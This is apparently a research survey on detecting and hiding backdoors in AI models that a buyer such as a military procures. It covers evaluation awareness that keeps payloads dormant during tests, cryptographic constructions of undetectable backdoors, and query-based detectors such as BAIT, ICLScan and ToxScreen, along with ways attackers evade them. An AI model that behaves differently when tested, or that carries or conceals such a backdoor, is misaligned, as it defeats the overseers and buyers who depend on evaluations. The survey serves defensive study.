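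According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much the choices changed or in which direction. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic did describe the behavioural effects and called them modest.

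None of these researchers planted a backdoor, but their results mean that a vendor who wants one to stay inactive during tests doesn't have to teach the model to recognise tests from scratch. The recognition doesn't have to be very accurate either, because the vendor can train the model to produce the payload only when the signs of real use are overwhelming. If the signs were that strong in one real conversation in five but only one test in 100,000, ten thousand tests would have less than a 10% chance of exposing the backdoor, while a force using the model every day would encounter the payload often.

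A buyer can respond by using real work as a test. Li and colleagues examined one version of this, in which the tester removes the last few messages from a recorded conversation and has the model under test write new ones. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the style of the model that wrote the rest still affected whether the conversation looked like a test. A force that tests Claude on its staff's old ChatGPT conversations would therefore leave a clue that this is a test. Conversations between its staff and an earlier Claude model would work better. Even then, the recordings would come from peacetime, so a payload reserved for war would stay dormant.

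### Predicting rare failures from common ones

Engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster they have never seen from smaller failures they have seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, either by asking many times or by reading the token probabilities, rather than only recording whether it did. Two queries that both produced harmless answers may turn out to have had a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a bad one.

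The highest probability in a set of queries tends to rise with the size of the set. Jones and colleagues found that when this probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by roughly a constant fraction. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

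Suppose the model has a backdoor, and the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the payload, while the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁵ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth with a tenfold increase in queries. If it shrinks by a sixth with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in a million will have a chance of about 0.13%. Now suppose that one query in a million contains a trigger that works 95% of the time. The forecast is then too low by a factor of more than 700. The ten queries used to make it almost certainly lacked the trigger, so they gave information only about the model's ordinary lapses, not the backdoor. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts require test queries and deployment queries to come from the same distribution, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

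The method could work on a backdoor that switches on gradually. If half of the trigger phrase makes the payload more likely, queries that contain that half will rise to the top of the list and alert the tester. But the test set must include such queries, and the tester must know which output to measure. An attacker can also remove this warning by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers. Adversarial training had a similar effect on some sleeper agents, which became less likely to respond to anything but their exact triggers.

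In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a different method that needs only text responses. They send a model 1,000 prompts, keep the tenth that produced the most extreme behaviour, and generate new prompts similar to those. They repeat this to reach rarer and rarer behaviour, then multiply the fractions kept at each stage to estimate its probability. They applied the method to excessively long responses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium reasoning setting, the length cut-off rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, and finally to the target of 6,000. After 3,700 queries, they estimated the probability of a response reaching that target at about one in 4,300.

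This works because response length varies by degrees, so a response of 1,022 tokens is a step towards one of 6,000. The patch rule may offer no such steps, because every photograph without the patch gets the same label, "soldier". All 1,000 results then tie, so the choice of the top tenth is arbitrary and the method becomes random sampling again. Even where the method works, its estimates depend heavily on the kind of prompt. Changing the small model that generates the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

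Other methods can estimate the probability of rarer events, but they need access to the model's internal activity, which queries don't provide. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses only 500 samples to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt, down to about one in 10,000. It alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, also by working on internal activity.

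Wu and Hilton tested two ways of estimating probabilities in the same range, using very small models with up to four layers. The first searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having searched. It was the more accurate of the two, but it will probably return zero if the search finds nothing, so it is no easier than finding the trigger. The second does not need to find an example of the output. It fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extends it to values that never occurred in the sample.

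Wu and Hilton explain why it could be useful to estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that looks random, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but anyone can estimate how often that code will appear by treating the outputs as random. For a model that might behave well only in tests, they suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a range of inputs "wide enough" to include anything that could occur in deployment. That would keep q from being zero but make it extremely small. If the inputs were random three-token strings and only one string was the trigger, q would be 10⁻¹⁵, a million times smaller than the probability of the rarest event in their experiments.

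### How much an alarm or a clean result is worth

Suppose a buyer has a reasonably good detector that catches 80% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. Suppose also that 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor, though nobody knows the real figure. The table shows how the detector would perform on 10,000 models, first against ordinary attackers and then against attackers who have tuned their backdoors until it catches only 5% of them.

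| | Detector catches 80% | Detector catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that set off the alarm | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Clean models that set off the alarm | 495 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 14% | 1% |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | 0.2% | 1% |

Against ordinary attackers, only about one alarm in seven is correct, because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. An alarm still raises the probability that a model has a backdoor from 1% to 14%, which would justify a closer look but hardly the cancellation of a contract. If a second detector with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the probability would rise to 72%, provided that the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Detectors that rely on the same clue tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the 495 alarms on clean models might also be useful, because Reese and colleagues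 found that models often pick up exploitable weaknesses by themselves, from misleading patterns in their training data.

A clean result from the same detector lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%. Against the tuned backdoors, a clean result leaves the risk at exactly 1%, because the detector flags 5% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones.

A buyer will rarely know which kind of attacker to expect. If half of the backdoors were tuned to evade the detector and half were not, a clean result would lower the risk to about 0.6%. A vendor can run a public detector on the finished model and try again as often as it likes, which a stranger who plants comments on web pages can't do. The Pentagon hides its test prompts from Anthropic, which gives some protection against this, but a vendor can still choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to contain.

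## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by querying

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that for some backdoors, no computationally feasible search, however clever, will work unless it also breaks widely used cryptography. In their scenario, a customer pays a company to train a classifier. The classifier does well on every test the customer can run, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

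### What counts as undetectable

The proofs involve three algorithms. Train takes examples and returns a classifier without a backdoor. Backdoor also takes examples, but returns a backdoored classifier and a secret key. Activate takes an ordinary input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input to which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The alteration is the trigger, and the changed answer is the payload.

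Suppose a tester receives a classifier that came from either Train or Backdoor and has to guess which. Let p₁ be the chance that the tester answers "backdoored" when the classifier came from Backdoor, and p₀ the chance of the same answer when it came from Train. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference |p₁ − p₀| is negligible for every efficient tester. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, where n is a security parameter that the attacker sets, like the length of a key. The difference is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n³, 1/n¹⁰ and every other fixed power of 1/n. The tester is then hardly better than a detector that flags 5% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones.

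A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester with query access cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if the tester still cannot detect it when also given every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because someone who holds the model can also run any query on it.

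Non-replicability is a separate property. A backdoor has it if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. The definition compares people who have seen triggered inputs with people who haven't, because even ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong), and anyone may find those by chance.

### From a checksum to a signature

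The 2022 paper starts with a simple backdoor that uses a checksum, a short summary calculated from the whole input. In a version for photographs, the model divides the pixels into 128 groups, adds up the brightness values in each group and checks whether each total is odd or even. If all 128 results match a secret pattern, the model gives the answer encoded in one other pixel, whatever the picture shows. Otherwise it classifies the picture normally.

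Someone who knows the pattern can trigger the backdoor in any photograph by changing at most 129 pixels by one level of brightness each, which nobody would see. Without the pattern, the chance of triggering it is one in 2¹²⁸ for each photograph, and trying every pattern at 1,000 queries a second would take about 10²⁸ years. Getting close doesn't help, because even if 127 of the 128 results match, the model's answer and any probability the interface reports are exactly what they would be without the backdoor.

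The checksum is therefore already enough to defeat a tester who can only query the model, but anyone who can read the network's structure can find the check and the secret pattern inside it. The backdoor is also replicable, because someone who knows the grouping and obtains one triggered photograph can work out the 128 results and reproduce them in any other picture.

Digital signatures fix the second problem. A signature scheme has two keys. The secret signing key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that depends on every part of the message. The public verification key lets anyone check that a signature matches a message, but doesn't help them produce one. Software companies use such schemes to prove that an update comes from them.

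The backdoored model treats each input as three parts: some content, one bit that gives the attacker's desired answer, and a possible signature on the other two. It uses a built-in verification key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the desired answer. Otherwise, it passes the whole input to the original classifier. Suppose the model sorts incoming reports into "urgent" and "routine". An accomplice of the vendor writes a report about a troop movement, signs it with the secret key and puts the signature at the bottom, where it looks like a long reference code. The model marks the report as routine. If anyone changes a word of the report, the signature is no longer valid and the original classifier labels it instead.

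Queries can't reveal this backdoor because the original and backdoored models give different answers only when the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can tell the models apart must have submitted at least one such input, and without the signing key, the tester must have forged the signature. Any efficient way to detect the backdoor by querying would therefore also be an efficient way to forge signatures, which a secure scheme rules out. Reading the verification key out of the model wouldn't help, since that key is public in any signature scheme. Nor would collecting triggered reports, because a secure scheme resists forgery even by someone who has seen many signed messages.

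The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor also adds little to the network's size. With one kind of signature, adding the backdoor to a network with d layers produces a network with either d or four layers, whichever is greater.

Fine-tuning access may not help the customer. Fine-tuning changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's output. If none of the customer's examples carries a valid signature, small changes to the signature check typically have no effect on the output, so training doesn't alter the check. The 2022 paper extends this idea by using three copies of a network that vote on each answer. Changing any single weight can't change the majority, so standard training never changes the weights. A customer would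 presumably notice that fine-tuning had stopped working, which makes this stronger version less useful to a spy.

### A backdoor hidden from someone who has the weights

Someone who can read the model's structure may spot the signature check, and the four researchers made no attempt to hide it from such a person. Their other main result does hide a backdoor from a tester with full access, but only in a simple kind of model called a random Fourier features network. This has a single hidden layer. Each unit i in that layer multiplies the input x by a list of random weights gᵢ, adds a random offset bᵢ and takes a cosine. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier's answer is the sign of the total:

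h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest vendor draws the random weights from a normal distribution. A dishonest one picks a secret vector k and draws them from a distribution that looks normal, except that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

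The vendor does nothing else wrong, so it could plant the backdoor and still prove to the customer that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, unless the proof also had to cover the random numbers.

To find this backdoor in the weights, a tester would have to distinguish the doctored distribution from the normal one, which is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would give quantum computers an efficient way to solve two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions: estimating the length of the shortest vector between grid points, and finding a full set of short independent vectors. Cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on the difficulty of such problems. The 2022 paper also gives a version of the backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a more common type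 that outputs zero when its input is negative. This version relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Neither version applies to a commercial language model, which has many layers and learns the weights in all of them. The researchers left open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof compares the weights with a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a finished model's weights.

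Anyone who obtains an input both with and without the cosine backdoor's trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key k, which works on every other input. Even if the backdoor stays hidden, the key may give the vendor little advantage over an enemy who has the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones it provides.

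### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights that training never changes, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The vendor alters the random weights so that adding a secret vector z to an input makes the input quite different but hardly changes the output. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's representation of an ankle boot picture was closer to its representation of a modified version of that picture than to its representation of another ankle boot picture. A backdoor like this could produce false matches or make a system miss a change.

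This backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the tester's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1% when a million numbers are reduced to 100. An unlimited tester could find z by searching, but honest models of this type contain such vectors too, so finding one proves little. Computing limits still matter for using the backdoor, because without z nobody can efficiently find pairs of inputs that the network confuses as badly.

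*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* uses sparse principal component analysis to hide a backdoor in an image classifier that has already been trained. It compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights have had noise added, so its guarantee assumes that an honest vendor might have added such noise.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a different approach for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues. They built cryptographic functions into the weights, as modules that run alongside the rest of the model. No efficient search can bring out the payload, even if the searcher has the weights. The design isn't fully undetectable in the white-box sense, so an inspector with the weights might notice something odd without being able to find out what it does. A buyer who can only query the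 model could not detect the modules or find out what they do.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show how to hide the backdoor from the inspector too. They assume that an honest vendor protects its trade secrets by scrambling its models before delivery with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally large programs with identical behaviour it came from. The vendor converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest vendor adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

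The backdoor stores a number produced by a pseudorandom generator and activates only when given a secret seed that generates that number. If the stored number were truly random instead, almost certainly no seed would generate it, so the backdoor could never activate and the circuit would behave exactly like the clean one. Obfuscation makes this circuit indistinguishable from the clean one, and a good pseudorandom generator makes the stored number indistinguishable from a random one. A tester who could detect the real backdoor would therefore have to break either the obfuscation or the generator.

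In a language model, the attacker has to hide the seed in a normal-looking prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that some method of hiding messages in text exists and give typing errors as an example, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 words and about 64 misspellings, so a real attacker would want a less noticeable method. The language version also leaves out the signature, so someone who intercepts a triggered prompt may be able to reuse its seed. The main obstacle is the obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known methods as far from practical and note that even the honest models in this scheme would have to contain obfuscated circuits, which would be unusual in a vendor's product.

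All of these proofs depend on assumptions that certain problems are hard, and those assumptions could be false. None relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve.

### Who could plant one

Every construction so far requires control over the model's structure, its weights or the random numbers used in training, so the vendor is the obvious suspect. An insider who can replace the finished model could add a signature check, but colleagues might notice the extra parts if they compared the file with the intended design.

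An outsider who can only poison training data is much more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn, such as a secure signature check.

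Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

The theorem helps a buyer less than it may appear to. Kaneko's defender has the weights and already has examples of triggered inputs, and the theorem is about recovering the full rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't rule out an outsider planting a long fixed password, which would be as hard to guess as the checksum's pattern. But the outsider can't be sure that the model will respond only to the exact password, and if near misses also work, a search can use them to work toward it.

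Even a vendor would have trouble using a signature to trigger a backdoor through a battlefield camera. The accomplice has to know the exact content before signing it, and nobody can predict every pixel of a photograph that an enemy drone will take. The 2022 paper suggests that error-correcting codes could make the trigger survive some noise, but the accomplice still wouldn't know the content in advance. A soldier could wear a patch with a password printed on it, much like a QR code, but anyone who captured the patch could copy it. Reports, emails and computer code suit the attacker better, because whoever writes them controls every character.

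### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A backdoor that no test can find still has to receive its trigger when the attacker uses it. If the buyer records the model's inputs and answers, the record will contain the trigger. An analyst who doubts the "routine" label on the signed report could change one word and run the model on it again. If the label switched to "urgent", the analyst would have good reason to investigate, though models without backdoors sometimes also change their answers after such a small edit.

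*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a trigger. In its game, the attacker first chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker makes a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x* but agrees with it on all except a tiny share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

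Picking the trigger at random favours the defender, since a real attacker would choose it. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the backdoor undetectable.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with a probability of about 1 minus a constant times dε. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. The defender collects the suspect model's answers to random inputs, uses them to predict its answer to the input being tested, and compares that prediction with the actual answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If ε is small, most samples contain no input on which the backdoor acts, so the predictions reflect the model's normal behaviour.

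In the game, the defender has the weights, but this method uses only the model's answers, so in principle a buyer could run it through queries. It also works best on the rarest triggers, which are the hardest for ordinary testing to find. However, each sample has to be much larger than d for the predictions to be accurate, but smaller than 1/ε to avoid the backdoor. If d were a billion, the buyer would need many billions of answers for each vote and enough computing power to learn from them. A buyer with the resources to do this for a frontier model could probably train its own model instead.

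Whether a defender with limited computing power can defend against a backdoor depends on the type of model. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn that type of model from examples. Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the questions used to sort an input and rejects the input if there are too many, because a rule that affects very few inputs must be deep in the tree. This defence requires access to the tree itself.

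If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence against backdoors works for all logic circuits. Large neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all neural networks. Researchers do not yet know whether one could work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

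A buyer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if some routine treatment would disable it. The computer scientist Or Zamir compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper proposes smoothing, in which the buyer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. If the model's output lies between −1 and 1, the averages for two inputs a distance r apart can differ by at most about 3.8r/σ, where σ is the spread of the noise. More noise makes a small trigger less effective but reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows σ can defeat the smoothing with a larger trigger. Smoothing would probably disable a trigger that changes 129 pixels by one level each, but a cloth patch on a sleeve would survive any noise that left the soldier recognisable.

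Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) identify another weakness in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. An attacker who wants the wrong answer for one input can also corrupt the answers to everything close to it. All of the noisy copies then get the wrong answer, and so does the average. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, because the corrupted region is a small part of all possible inputs.

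Their alternative is to query the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo n, so that totals wrap around like hours on a clock, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. Instead of asking for x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and asks the program to add the two results. Each attempt fails at most 45% of the time, because it uses the program three times. Since that is less than half, the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common answer, without learning which sums the program gets wrong.

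Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work on machine learning models if the correct answers have enough mathematical structure. When the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the buyer can fix the model's answers one at a time. When they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the buyer can produce an entire clean model. The methods need only queries and, in some cases, correctly labelled examples. They assume nothing about the model that the buyer can't check directly, and they work however the vendor hid the backdoor, including with a signature.

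The task itself must have this structure, though. A convoy's fuel consumption might be close enough to linear in its loads that a buyer could calculate it from the model's predictions for random other convoys. Nobody has a comparable formula for deciding whether a photograph shows a soldier or a civilian, or for combining summaries of unrelated intelligence reports into a summary of the one the buyer needs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

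## Methods that look for backdoors through queries alone

No query-based test can detect a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, but most backdoors in published experiments are much simpler. Researchers create them by fine-tuning a model on examples that pair a trigger with a payload, and this training often has side effects that a tester can measure without knowing the trigger. For instance, the payload may become unusually probable, or the model may respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. The methods below look for these side effects, either before a model is deployed or while it is running.

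### Searching for the payload instead of the trigger

The traditional approach is trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a model to an input that sets off its backdoor. With an image classifier, the tester picks a label, such as "civilian", and searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to every picture. With a language model, the payload (the output the backdoor produces) could be any text instead of one of a few labels, so the tester has to search for the trigger and the payload together. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, adapted five existing search methods to this task, and their average ROC-AUC was 0.61, not much better than guessing.

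BAIT, a method that came out in 2025, searches only for the payload. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger. The model learns to connect the trigger with the sentence, but it also learns to connect each word of the sentence with the next, and those connections work without the trigger.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that 1% of the training answers contain the payload, and that one in 100,000 of the other answers opens with the payload's first few words. Once those words appear in an answer, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the rest of the payload follows. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each further token. If the payload is m tokens long, hardly ever occurs in clean answers, and appears in full with probability α when the trigger is present, the bound for the t-th token is roughly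 α^((t + 1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, every token after the first has a probability of at least 78%.

BAIT needs token probabilities and 20 ordinary prompts. It works as follows.

1. Take one token from the model's vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to all 20 prompts.
2. Read the probabilities of the next token and average them over the prompts.
3. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the answer. If a few tokens compete, look one step further ahead for each of the top five and keep the one with the most certain continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this starting token.
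4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities along the sequence.
5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

In the kidnapping example, the search needed the look-ahead to choose the correct word. After "We", "are" had an average probability of 26%, compared with 17% for the correct word, "have". But "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 99%, while the best continuation of "are" reached only 17%.

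BAIT produces a suspicious sentence as well as a score, so an analyst can judge whether the sentence looks malicious. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models. In the main comparison of 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT missed one backdoored model and raised one false alarm, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. It made no mistakes on another 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues also planted backdoors in three OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, through the company's fine-tuning interface. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly, although OpenAI returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

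For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the first step alone takes two million queries. At 1,000 queries a second and a hundredth of a cent per query, it would take about half an hour and cost about $200, which is trivial for a defence ministry.

BAIT's main limitation is that the payload has to be a fixed piece of text. An attacker who knows about BAIT can also weaken the connections between the payload's words by scattering fragments of it through normal answers. Shen and colleagues had to use 40% of the training data for poisoned examples and these decoys before the score dropped to 0.89, just under the threshold. By then the quality of the model's ordinary answers had fallen by a third, and the payload appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger. A buyer could also lower the threshold, at the risk of more false alarms.

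Rewording the payload is a better way to evade the scan. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on 20 versions of the same message, with 10% of the data poisoned, the score fell to 0.53. The trigger then worked only 49% of the time, so they consider the attack less harmful, but that rate might be enough for an enemy. Doubling the poisoned data raised the success rate to 91% and the score to 0.94, which was high enough for BAIT to detect the backdoor.

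Many military payloads would have no fixed wording. A model backdoored to leave out reports about one unit would write a different summary each time, so there is no sentence for BAIT to find. In a classifier, the payload is one of a few known labels, so discovering that the model can answer "civilian" is not evidence of a backdoor.

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, also look for text that a model produces with suspicious certainty. Their IARPA-funded method needs the model's output scores (from which a tester can calculate token probabilities), its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a clean model of the same type. It compares the two models' probabilities for the first token and keeps the 600 that the suspect model favours most. It then pairs each of these with a common opening word and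 has the suspect model continue the text. Any run of at least five tokens with probabilities of 90% or more becomes a candidate.

Harmless phrases can also produce such runs, so the method then changes each candidate's capitalization and punctuation and checks how often the same response comes back. On 12 versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, half of them backdoored, it achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0. A search that considered more continuations scored 0.97 because one harmless sequence survived all the changes.

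A military buyer's main difficulty is getting a clean model to compare with the suspect one. Meta publishes Llama 2, so anyone can get an original copy. But nobody outside Anthropic can get a version of Claude that is known to be clean, and an earlier version wouldn't be a useful reference if Anthropic itself were the suspect.

### Tests that need only text

ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes how it works. The tester writes a prompt in which most examples show correct answers, but a small share show a made-up trigger followed by the suspected payload. The tester then sends new inputs containing that trigger. A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples, while a backdoored model is much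 more likely to produce the payload, presumably because it has already learned to connect a signal with that kind of payload. The tester flags the model if the payload appears more often than a threshold set just below the share of examples with the trigger.

ICLScan takes 10 to 20 queries, and its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of backdoors caught) were both close to 100%. But the tester has to know what type of payload to look for, and the method fails if the payload changes from one answer to the next. It would suit a buyer with a specific suspicion, such as that a programming assistant inserts a particular malicious command.

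In self-feeding, Hasan and Hossain's own method, the tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. Each step is a new conversation, so the model receives only its last answer. The tester hopes the text will drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. The tester doesn't have to guess the payload beforehand, but must recognise it on sight.

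Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 self-feeding chains on each. The payload appeared in 23 of the 120 chains, a recall of 19.2%, and at least once in every model except Gemma-3. The researchers don't know why self-feeding failed on Gemma-3. When they instead sent each prompt ten times, they found a payload for only one of the 120 prompt-model combinations.

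Its precision was 92.0%, calculated per chain rather than per model. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, whose answers happened to mention surveillance. A buyer deciding model by model would have flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Stopping each chain after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught the same five models, but the researchers worked this out after seeing the results.

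The experiment was also unusually favourable to the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and their triggers were requests such as "delete all files". Self-feeding puts the model's own text where a user's message normally goes. Most user messages in training had been triggers, so the model tended to write one. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the eighth answer contained a request for database credentials and the ninth contained the payload. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the method could do much worse at realistic poisoning rates, which they put at 1% to 3%. An outsider who poisons web text would control a far smaller share of the training data.

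### Trying candidate triggers one at a time

An attacker has to be able to write the trigger, so a tester can also list candidate triggers and try them all. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this approach in *ToxScreen*. They built roughly 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained clean versions for comparison.

Depending on the payload, a model stopped refusing harmful requests, labelled harmful messages as safe, answered in a very negative tone, or was negative only about Elon Musk. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a set of expressions for Joe Biden, and prompts in young people's slang. For the models that disparaged Musk, the trigger was a mention of him. The poisoned share of the data was 1%, 5% or 10%.

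For the look-up test, Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the true trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, measured how often the unwanted behaviour appeared, and ranked the candidates by that rate. They did this for 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of them and among the top three in 17. In some of the others, the model had barely learned the backdoor. For example, the best attempt to make the 70-billion-parameter model negative in tone worked on only 8% of triggered prompts.

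Testing 24,000 candidate triggers on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million queries, which would take one hour and cost $360 at the speed and price assumed for BAIT. A tester could reduce the cost by first trying each candidate on three prompts and dropping those that never produced the payload. A trigger that works 90% of the time would fail on all three only once in a thousand times.

Although the researchers had access to the weights, the look-up itself needs only text. But they gave it three pieces of information that a buyer would lack:

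- The true trigger was on the list. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than one time in five, and would never include a phrase about the year.
- They inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the start or end of the prompt.
- They knew which behaviour to measure.

The 14 first places therefore show that a tester can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that a buyer would have thought to try it. A full sweep of a 100,000-token vocabulary over 150 prompts would still be cheap, at about $1,500, but it would cover only single-token triggers.

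A backdoor trained into a version of Llama-3.1-8B to respond to expressions for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. If a backdoor tied to one military unit spread to similar units in this way, a tester could find it without trying the exact unit. An attacker could probably limit the spread by training the model to answer normally when it sees the other names.

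### Why jailbreaks look like backdoors

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own rules. Some strings do this without anyone having planted them, which causes false alarms in any search for triggers that switch off refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token in the look-up made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, but the planted trigger still stood out at 97%. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the true trigger's first-place rank did not set it apart. In other cases, random tokens ranked above the true trigger, which placed 23rd or 345th.

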